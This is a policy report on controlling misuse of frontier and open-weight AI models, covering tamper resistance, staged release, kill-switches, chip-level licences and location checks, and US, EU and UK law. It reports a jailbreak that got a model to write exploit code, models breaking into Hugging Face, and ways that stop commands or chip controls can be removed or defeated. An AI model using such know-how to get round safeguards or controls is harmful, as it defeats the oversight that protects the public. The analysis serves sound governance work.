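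Defences have been difficult to compare because researchers tested them in different ways. *TamperBench* (2026), which describes itself as the first common benchmark for tamper resistance, tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Common tests make it harder for a developer to pass off a weak defence as strong by choosing an easy test, but they can't cover tampering methods that nobody has thought of yet.

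### The case for publishing weights

Open weights have large benefits, and most of their users don't want to harm anyone. A hospital or law firm can run an open model on its own computers without sending confidential records to another company, and the model's provider can't unexpectedly change or withdraw it. Outside researchers can examine the weights to study how the model works and check the developer's claims about it. Some safety research is impossible without access to weights, and UK AISI relies on open weights for part of its work.

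Openness also reduces dependence on a few firms. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also describes East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease from the plant's leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone. A large AI company might never have built either product. These examples support open models in general more than the publication of every frontier model, since a model that recognises diseased leaves can't be used to plan an attack. A rule that covered only the most capable models would not affect most such projects, though it could still harm those that build on the largest open models.

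The argument that open weights help defenders also applies to powerful models. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Moonshot argues that open models help people check old software that rarely gets a security review. Defenders who can't get access to a restricted model such as Claude Mythos Preview have the most to gain from open models.

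Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, considers Delangue's claim overstated. He says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, while a hospital cannot. Both have a point, because finding a flaw helps only defenders who can fix it. An open model may strengthen a capable security team and still leave a hospital worse off if criminals get the same model. The defence argument is also weaker for physical attacks, because people and public places can't be patched the way software can.

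### Testing and staged release

Several proposals aim to keep these benefits while restricting the most dangerous releases. Özcan and colleagues want a tiered system in which developers may publish a model only after providing credible evidence that its risks are manageable. Less capable models could remain fully open, and others might go only to vetted researchers. Tse and colleagues argue that open models should have stricter capability limits than closed ones, because the developer of an open model can't rely on monitoring and banning users after release.

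For such limits to work, developers have to test what the model could do without its safeguards and how hard it would be for someone to teach it more. Checking whether it refuses harmful requests isn't enough, since the refusals may not hold once the weights are public. Developers also need to finish testing before release, when a bad result can still lead to a delay, another round of filtering or a decision to keep the model closed.

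A staged release creates time for this. The developer first offers the model through its own service, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights later if nothing alarming turns up. Moonshot released its models this way, but it waited only 11 days for Kimi K3 and 12 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It announced the deadline for Kimi K3's weights before UK AISI and CAISI had reported, and it kept to that deadline. Kimi K3's fairly modest scores may have justified going ahead. But a waiting period protects the public only if the developer is willing to change its plans, and 11 days is very little time to test for biological, chemical and cyber risks.

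Moonshot now follows the principle that its open models should not extend the frontier of cyber capability. It says that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The principle gives defenders some warning, and few developers have published anything as specific, but it sets no upper limit. If closed models become able to disable a power grid, the principle would allow an open model with the same ability soon afterwards, without the closed models' filters and account bans. A fixed limit like the one Tse and colleagues propose would not rise as closed models improve.

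Each of these policies also depends on what other developers do. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. An attacker can choose the most capable model anyone has published, so a single careless release can undo every other developer's precautions.

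## Can a misused model be switched off?

A provider can quickly switch off a model that runs on its own servers. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models from all customers worldwide within hours of a government order. Nobody has a similar way to stop a copy running on an attacker's own computers. Chips that work only with permission might change that one day, but they are still at the research stage.

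### Four kinds of kill-switch

People use the word "kill-switch" for several different controls, which are in different hands and fail in different ways.

The provider of a hosted model can close one customer's account or withdraw the whole model. Closing an account doesn't affect other customers, but the provider first has to identify the account being used for harm. Withdrawing the model also stops attackers the provider has never noticed, but it cuts off every honest user.

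A machine's operator can end the program, cut the power or press an emergency stop. This works well against faults, and it can help if an outsider hijacks the machine and the operator notices. It gives no protection when the operator is the attacker, because an extremist who sets an agent to work can stop it at any time but doesn't want to.

A hosting company, which rents out servers, can cut off a customer's machines whatever model they are running, without help from the model's developer. But it may not know it has a reason to until it receives a complaint or a call from the police.

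A chip could also be built to run only with a valid licence from its maker or a government. In principle, this switch would still work if the chip were stolen.

To stop a model, a government usually has to order or persuade one of these companies to act, unless its police can reach the machine running it. Stopping the model may not stop an attack, because malicious software that an agent has already installed on a victim's network keeps running, and someone who has received a finished plan no longer needs the chatbot.

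### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

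Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had put both models under export controls. Anthropic now needed a licence to supply them to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own foreign employees.

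Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, although the letter did not tell it to cut off Americans. Its other models stayed available. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the practical effect "a global kill switch" and says it was the first time anyone had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

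Legal scholar Peter Swire told Scientific American that the administration's real goal was to block everyone, including Americans. If so, the worldwide shutdown was the purpose of the order rather than a side effect. Outsiders could not easily check this because, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted at the time, the government had published neither the order nor its reasons.

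On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that, in more than 99 percent of cases, blocks the technique Amazon reported. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the requests the filter blocks. The filter also catches harmless requests more often during routine programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users also complained about blocks on basic biology questions.

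### What the government and Anthropic argued

The government argued that the jailbreak was serious and that Anthropic had been slow to deal with it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. But in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic says that officials first asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, without giving details, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

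Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that were already known. It said that no provider could currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, so recalling models on this standard would halt new releases across the industry. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

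Anthropic later tested eight other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration code as Fable 5. This is strong evidence that the examples in Amazon's report gave an attacker little that other models couldn't provide. A more persistent user might still have got further, and Fox Business reported that the workaround had opened up the full hacking abilities of the more restricted model. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

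### Speed, reach and cost

The suspension shows that a provider can withdraw a frontier model worldwide in one evening. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The shutdown also affected people who used the model through other companies' products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses to look for internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents that sent requests to either model.

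The conditions were unusually easy, though, because Anthropic obeyed the order, controlled access to the models, and faced no attacker trying to keep them running. No public evidence suggests the shutdown interrupted an attack. Anyone misusing Fable 5 could have switched to Opus 4.8 or another company's model, which Anthropic said could do everything described in Amazon's report.

Withdrawing a model to stop a few attackers also takes it away from everyone else. If 1,000 of a model's 200 million users were attackers, a shutdown would cut off about 200,000 honest users for each attacker. That could be worthwhile for a few days if the attackers were about to black out a country, but it is hard to justify when the provider can find and close the attackers' accounts.

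Security specialists were among those who lost access. Nearly 150 of them signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They feared that AI companies would start removing abilities that defenders use to find and repair flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. The extra false alarms after Fable 5 returned suggest she was at least partly right.

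The British member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes politicians across Europe calling for AI that Washington could not switch off. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that unilateral control might give the United States more leverage at first but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later. Using a kill-switch can therefore reduce its future reach, for example if customers move to open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they run on the customers' own machines.

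### Location checks in chips

A provider cannot switch off a model running on someone else's hardware, so some researchers want to build controls into the chips. Most of these proposals aim to stop chip smuggling or to verify agreements between states, and only some would let anyone turn a chip off.

Location checks are the most mature. A trusted server sends a message to a chip and measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the signal goes there and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. An exporter can use several servers in known places to check whether a chip is roughly where it should be. Dorsey (2026) says in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated this method on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

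Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate such checks as new but highly effective, and think exporters or officials could introduce them in about a year. Visual inspections are easier to fool, because a dummy server can look real even though it has no working chip to answer a message. The paper cites a 2026 indictment in which prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of using dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

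But a location check can only reveal a problem, which somebody still has to investigate and act on. In the United States, that would be the job of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which Avellar and Grunewald describe as short of money and reliant on outdated technology. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to locate chips through mobile networks, tries to address this by building enforcement into the hardware.

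The Chip Security Act, a US bill that lawmakers were considering adding to the annual defence bill in November 2026, would require exporters to verify where advanced chips are. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives had told Congressman Bill Foster the opposite. Foster cosponsors the bill and has nothing from them in writing, but the demonstration on H100 chips supports this account.

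Nvidia publicly opposes kill-switches in its chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which campaigns for the bill of the same name, quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill requires a kill-switch. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that the bill would still have officials study whether to add further mechanisms, including a kill-switch. Foster plans a separate bill that would go further and require a licence to operate an advanced chip.

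### Licences that expire

Sending an "off" signal to a chip fails if the chip is hidden and disconnected from the internet. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes a chip that stops by default and needs regular permission to continue.

In Petrie's design, each chip contains thousands of small security circuits, and each circuit controls some essential part of the chip's work. A circuit starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. It generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, which returns a digitally signed licence valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence. The licence adds to the allowance, and every operation reduces it. When the allowance reaches zero, the part of the chip's work that the circuit controls stops. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would need fewer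 than 400 million, or less than half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

The main advantage is that an attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without breaking the chip. But Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of at least 10,000 chips. An extremist group running one stolen model might need far fewer, and tampering that is too slow for 10,000 chips could be practical for a handful.

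A licence also controls the chip without revealing what the chip is used for. The same chip could run a hospital's model in the morning and an attacker's in the afternoon. To stop the attacker, the authority would need a reason to refuse the next licence and then have to wait for the current allowance to run out.

No such system is close to widespread use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that on-chip metering, which counts a chip's operations, still lacked working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to spread. On that estimate, if development began in January 2027, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035.

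### Objections to chip-level switches

New circuits don't affect chips that people already own. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposed adding licences to some existing chips through their firmware, the basic software that controls a device. It estimated that this could be possible within a year, but acknowledged that physical attacks could defeat it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers firmware licences on current chips very unlikely to be secure against states. They might still stop a less capable group if the update was installed before the group got the chip.

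Tampering remains a problem for new chips too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges" for checks that rely on the chip itself. Ansari argues for a more modest standard, in which tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. That suits a treaty between governments that allow inspections, but would help little against a hidden group whose chips nobody could inspect.

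Governments could also abuse a chip-level switch. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) considers chips that restrict themselves when they can't confirm an approved location. Whoever ran the servers that confirm locations could disable a particular chip by refusing to answer it. The paper suggests hiding each chip's identity from the servers, or letting chips accept confirmation from servers in several countries, so that no single government could shut the chips down. But hiding the identity would make it harder to switch off a known attacker's chip.

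The June suspension strengthened this worry. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. The defence secretary, whose department was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the order. None of this proves that the motive was political, but it explains why a foreign hospital, or an American company out of favour with the White House, might not want hardware that officials could turn off.

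An attacker could also try to trigger the switch. Petrie warns that someone who destroyed all the licensing keys could permanently disable every chip that depended on them, while someone who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences. Cutting the connection to the licensing authority would also stop chips once their allowances ran out. An extremist who wanted disruption might prefer disabling chips to running a model.

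Petrie recommends storing backup keys in several places, requiring approval by several independent parties, and issuing licences that last for days so that engineers have time to restore a broken connection. Longer licences make an accidental or malicious shutdown less likely, but they let a real attacker keep working for longer.

### Five cases

Who can stop a misused model, and how fast, depends mostly on where it is running. Except for the time a provider needs to cut off a hosted model, the times below are rough judgements, because there are few public cases to measure.

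| Case | Who can stop it | How fast | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted account | The provider | Minutes to hours once it notices the misuse | Answers, notes, stolen data, installed malware, and accounts elsewhere |
| Unauthorised hosted access | The provider, or the owner of the stolen login | Minutes to hours once somebody finds the intrusion | The same, plus any other stolen logins |
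| An open-weight model on rented servers | The hosting company or inference provider, sometimes after a police or court order | Hours with a cooperative company; weeks or never with an uncooperative one | The weights, which the attacker can run elsewhere |
| A copy on private hardware | Police or soldiers who find the machine | Days to years, depending on the search | Any copy the search misses |
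| A model on board a weapon | The operator, if there is a working link; otherwise defenders who disable the weapon | Seconds to minutes, which may be too late | Other weapons and the attacker's copies of the software |

With hosted models, most of the delay comes from detecting the misuse. The French-speaking activist used stolen API keys to run attacks for a month before Anthropic disrupted the operation. Cancelling a stolen key also temporarily cuts off its rightful owner, so a provider may hesitate if the key belongs to a hospital.

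A company that rents out servers has useful evidence but may not know what it means. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power and network use, but only when nobody was trying to hide it. Because that result concerned training, it is little help in spotting a group that runs a finished model, and even less in telling a violent aim from an innocent one. If one company turns a customer away, the customer can also spread the work among several others.

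Private hardware is much harder to find. A large cluster uses enough electricity and gives off enough heat for investigators to locate it, although Ansari notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation. A small model on a home computer can't be found this way. Chip licences could eventually help with large clusters, but covering home computers would mean licensing consumer chips too, which would affect many millions of ordinary owners. For now, police have to find the attacker by using informants and tracing purchases and messages.

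Defenders have the least time to switch off a model when it is used in a weapon. If the weapon relies on a hosted model, the provider can cut the connection, as OpenAI did with the voice-controlled rifle. If a drone carries its recognition model on board, no provider can do this. An army can build a recall command into its own drones, but an attacker who wants a drone to hit a crowd has no reason to include one, so defenders have to stop the drone itself.

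### Stop commands inside the weights

A developer could try to build an off switch into the model, for example by training it to stop work when it receives a secret phrase or to refuse every request after a certain date. This might work on an unaltered copy, and it could help an honest company regain control of an agent that an outsider had tricked.

A shutdown phrase or expiry date built into a model gives little assurance against someone who holds the weights. The holder runs the program that uses the weights and decides what text reaches the model, so the developer has no guaranteed way to deliver the phrase. The model also has no clock, so it can get the date only from that program. Even if the model stops, the holder still has the file and can start it again.

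A stop command, like refusal, is a trained behaviour, so the holder can remove it by further training. Tamper-resistant training might delay this, but the holder can keep an untouched copy and start again if an attempt fails. The developer would probably never learn whether the command still worked.

A stop command might also endanger honest users. If the same phrase stopped every copy of a popular open-weight model, anyone who discovered it could shut down the businesses and hospitals that relied on the model. The developer could not change the phrase in those copies. Attackers who had removed the command from their copy would be unaffected.

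Many of the strongest safeguards, such as the filters on Fable 5, are not in the main model's weights, so someone who stole only those weights would not get the safeguards. A developer has a better chance of keeping control if it encrypts the weights so that they work only on hardware that needs the developer's permission to run them. But this would not protect any copy that had left such hardware in readable form.

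## What do governments require, and what do their rules leave out?

The binding rules on frontier models, in California and the European Union, mainly require large developers to plan for catastrophes, protect their models and report serious incidents. American federal schemes for testing models before release are voluntary, and Britain has no general AI law. Most of these rules and schemes focus on hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over AI. They mostly don't cover a conventional bombing planned with a chatbot's help, although criminal law still applies to the bomber.

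### Federal policy in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It set up the main federal scheme for reviewing models before release. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme.

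The order expressly doesn't authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the scheme as voluntary in form but says it builds "significant institutional architecture". That seems right, because a later government that wanted compulsory review would already have the tests and the staff.

The government also kept its powers under other laws. Ten days after the order, it used export controls in a way that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An American developer with no duty to submit a model for review can therefore still face a directive after release that effectively takes the model off the market.

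The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under separate voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). Under the accord, each company should have controls that monitor its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee all of it (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International,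 2026, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*).

The accord originally had no dates, but the White House published some in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a first compliance meeting of the board committee.

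The auditors' findings have no deadline, so a company could meet every other deadline before anyone has audited anything. The auditors will also judge whether a company's own controls work. If those controls overlook bomb plots, the company could do well in the audit without fixing that gap. Amazon, which published the best American open-weight model in the December comparison, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

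The closest Congress has come to an AI law specifically about terrorism is the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, which the House passed in November 2025. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats Posed by AI-Enabled Terrorism* (2026), it would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess annually how terrorist organisations use generative AI. Senators Rick Scott and Cynthia Lummis introduced a companion bill in June 2026. LegiScan's *US HB1736* (2025) lists the House bill as pending in the Senate's homeland security committee, and the companion went to the same committee. Neither bill had advanced by early September. Both will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first.

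The House bill concerns "terrorist organizations", while the Senate bill's official title, in the U.S. Congress' *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2026), refers to the use of generative AI "for terrorism", which could include lone attackers. However, the Office of Senator Rick Scott's *Sen. Rick Scott Introduces Legislation to Track Terrorist Organizations* (2026) describes the Senate bill as being about designated groups. The Senate bill would also make the assessments public, which would be useful because the best public count of cases now comes from a campaigning organisation. Neither bill's assessments would require AI companies to do anything.

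### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which must cover how they protect unreleased weights from theft. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

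Under the law, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that discovered a theft might therefore have no duty under that definition to report it until someone had been hurt, and by then the thief could have passed on copies.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both states' laws could face a federal challenge, because the president signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to contest state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy.

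### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

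Companies may sign a code of practice, which sets out the requirements in detail, to show that they comply. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including both insiders and non-state outsiders. This would cover terrorist groups and staff who sympathise with extremists. Signatories must also report a serious security breach, such as the theft of model weights, within five days of learning of it, even if nobody has been hurt.

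The code exempts a model from its security commitments if some open-weight model is more capable. This is mostly sensible, since a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one that anyone can download for free. But a closed model that is weaker overall might still contain dangerous knowledge that the open model's developer had filtered out.

The Act doesn't exempt open-weight models from the duties on systemic risk. A developer outside Europe has to comply if it puts such a model on the EU market. The Commission can fine a company with European customers, but would have more trouble enforcing the Act against a developer that has no business in Europe and whose weights are already on thousands of computers.

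### Britain

British terrorism law is broad enough to cover most people who would use a chatbot to prepare an attack. Under the Terrorism Act 2006, anyone who intends to commit terrorism and does something to prepare for it can go to prison for life. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, it's an offence to collect, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Someone who saved a chatbot's attack plan could be guilty of both offences, and prosecutors wouldn't have to show that the plan would have worked.

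The law is much less clear about people who build or alter a chatbot. Jonathan Hall, the government's reviewer of terrorism legislation, pointed out in 2024 that only humans can commit terrorism offences, and that it is hard to identify a person legally responsible for what a chatbot generates. A court might also have to decide whether a file of weights "contains" the information a model can produce, because a person can't read a bomb recipe in the weights even if the model would supply one on request.

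Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models with their developers' agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office proposed using Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The compact is still a proposal. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, so binding duties on developers may be some way off.

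### Shutdown duties

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with shutdown requirements for AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", stopping the training and every copy under its control. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies renting out enough computing power to train such a model would have had to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using.

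Early drafts alarmed developers of open-weight models, who could not have stopped copies on other people's computers. The words "controlled by a developer" in the final text met that objection but also exempted the copies an extremist would be most likely to use. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it regulated models by their cost and size, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. His argument about smaller models is strong for weapons, because the recognition models on drones are tiny.

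SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, kept the requirements to publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report safety incidents to the state, but lengthened the usual reporting deadline from 72 hours to 15 days. It dropped both of SB 1047's shutdown duties. This may have made little difference for hosted models, since Anthropic withdrew two models within hours in June 2026 without any such law. The duty on companies that rent out computing power was probably the greater loss. Those companies can shut down an open-weight model running on their servers when its developer can't, and SB 1047 would also have made them identify the customers concerned.

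The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, although a recall can't retrieve published weights. The Act also requires that a human be able to interrupt "high-risk" systems, such as those that control critical infrastructure, but the EU has postponed the rules for these systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

US Senator John Kennedy proposed the AI Emergency Button Act in September 2026. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* reports that the bill would make AI companies build an emergency off switch for superintelligent models. Kennedy asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul objected that Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology, so the Senate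 did not vote on the bill. A day earlier, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect this bill or two other AI bills to advance.

Kennedy's bill responded to fears of AI acting on its own, though such a switch could also stop some misuse of hosted models.

### Whether terrorism falls between the categories

Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism argues that official testing merely assumes terrorist misuse falls under cyber, biological or chemical risk. The wording of the main rules and schemes largely supports his claim for the United States, but less so for Europe.

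| Rule or scheme | Harms it names | Does it cover a bombing planned with a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order (model tests) | Hacking | No |
| CAISI agreements | Hacking, biological and chemical threats | Not by name |
| White House accord | Risks "including" hacking, biological and chemical threats | Only if the company chooses to include it |
| California's SB 53 | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by an AI without meaningful human oversight; loss of control | Almost never |
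| EU code of practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation; other systemic risks the developer identifies | Possibly |

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk can exclude the most common cases. A risk counts only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The bombing plans that GAO's investigators obtained might meet that threshold. But a conventional bomb isn't one of the listed weapons, and the attack wouldn't count as a crime by an AI if a person planned and carried it out, because that person would provide human oversight. The law also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, and GAO said the information in the plans was.

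Most known cases would fail on size as well, since the deaths in Tech Against Terrorism's tracker average only about two per case.

Testing first for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons makes sense, because a pandemic could kill far more people than any bomb and these fields have specialists who can tell a dangerous answer from a wrong one. Official bodies have also done some work on other threats. GAO tested for a bombing, though only as an audit, and Britain's AI Security Institute set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office in 2025.

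Still, former Boko Haram members described only conventional uses of AI, so the tests largely miss what terrorists are known to do. Hadley wants developers and governments to treat terrorism as its own category, measure a model's willingness to help separately from the quality of its help, and publish the results. The NSA's classified hacking tests suggest a compromise in which officials could keep the most dangerous questions secret but publish the scores.

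Hadley also wants developers to test, before releasing an open-weight model, how easily others could remove its safeguards. Hosting sites would have duties too, and inference providers would check customers who run altered models at scale. These checks could cover some users that SB 53 and the White House accord miss, because the rules would apply to whoever runs the model as well as to the company that trained it.

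### Criminal liability for altering a model

Another proposal is to punish people who alter a model so that it will help with violence. Hall has recommended that ministers consider an offence of creating or possessing a computer program designed to stir up hatred. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 offers a template, as it included an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate child sexual abuse images. But Hall's version would miss some dangerous models, because a model altered to plan attacks might produce nothing hateful or ideological.

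A new offence would be most useful against people who alter and share models without planning an attack themselves. Existing law covers many of the others. In the United States, it has been a crime since 1999 to teach somebody to make a bomb while intending them to use it for a federal crime of violence, or knowing that they intend to. It is also a crime to knowingly provide services to a designated terrorist organisation such as Boko Haram. Both laws depend on what the person knew or intended. A company that did not know it was serving Boko Haram would not be guilty. Someone who posted an altered model for anyone to download, and never asked who wanted it, would probably not be guilty either.

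Intent is also the hardest part of a new offence to write. Safety researchers remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, and security companies do it to study malicious software. Requiring proof of a violent purpose would protect them, but it would also protect anyone who shared an altered model without saying why. If possessing an altered model were enough, the law could criminalise researchers and hobbyists who had harmed nobody. A middle course would be to require proof that the person knew of, or deliberately ignored, a serious risk of violent use, and to exempt legitimate testing.

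The offence would be hard to enforce however it was worded, because people can alter a model at home and share it anonymously, often from another country. Police would mostly find altered models on computers they had already seized for other reasons. The offence could then help them charge someone before an attack, and it would give hosting sites a clear legal reason to remove such models, but it would do little to help police find unknown attackers.

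The objection about speech is strongest in the United States. The First Amendment protects even advocacy of violence unless the speaker intends to provoke imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. American courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech, but they have not settled whether to treat model weights the same way. A ban on models that express extremist views would probably fail, but a ban on supplying a model to someone known to be planning an attack would have a much better chance, because it would punish knowingly helping with a crime, as the bomb-making law already does.

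## How likely is the full scenario?

In the full scenario, a group obtains a frontier model, gives it a violent aim, connects it to weapons and leaves it running until it succeeds. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely this is, because it has never happened. Terrorism scholars mostly consider it very unlikely in the near future. They disagree more about which lesser dangers to worry about and how much effort a very unlikely disaster deserves.

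### Cheap, simple and proven tools

Some scholars expect AI to make terrorists more efficient without changing much of what they do. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argue this using the theory of affordances. An affordance is something a tool lets a particular user do, whether or not its designer intended it. Manufacturers build lorries to carry goods, but terrorists have used them to kill pedestrians. A false affordance is something a tool only seems to offer, such as expert advice from a chatbot that is confidently wrong.

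The article combines two existing checklists of what attracts violent groups to a technology, 19 items in all, into three tests. Capability is what the tool can do, availability is how easily the group can use it, and effect is what using it achieves, physically or in people's minds. Generative AI does well on availability, although only 13 percent of people in Chad had internet access in 2025. On capability, the article finds that AI speeds up propaganda and research on targets, but finds little evidence of new methods of attack. It argues that AI propaganda may have little effect, because everyone else can now produce more content too and people have only so much attention.

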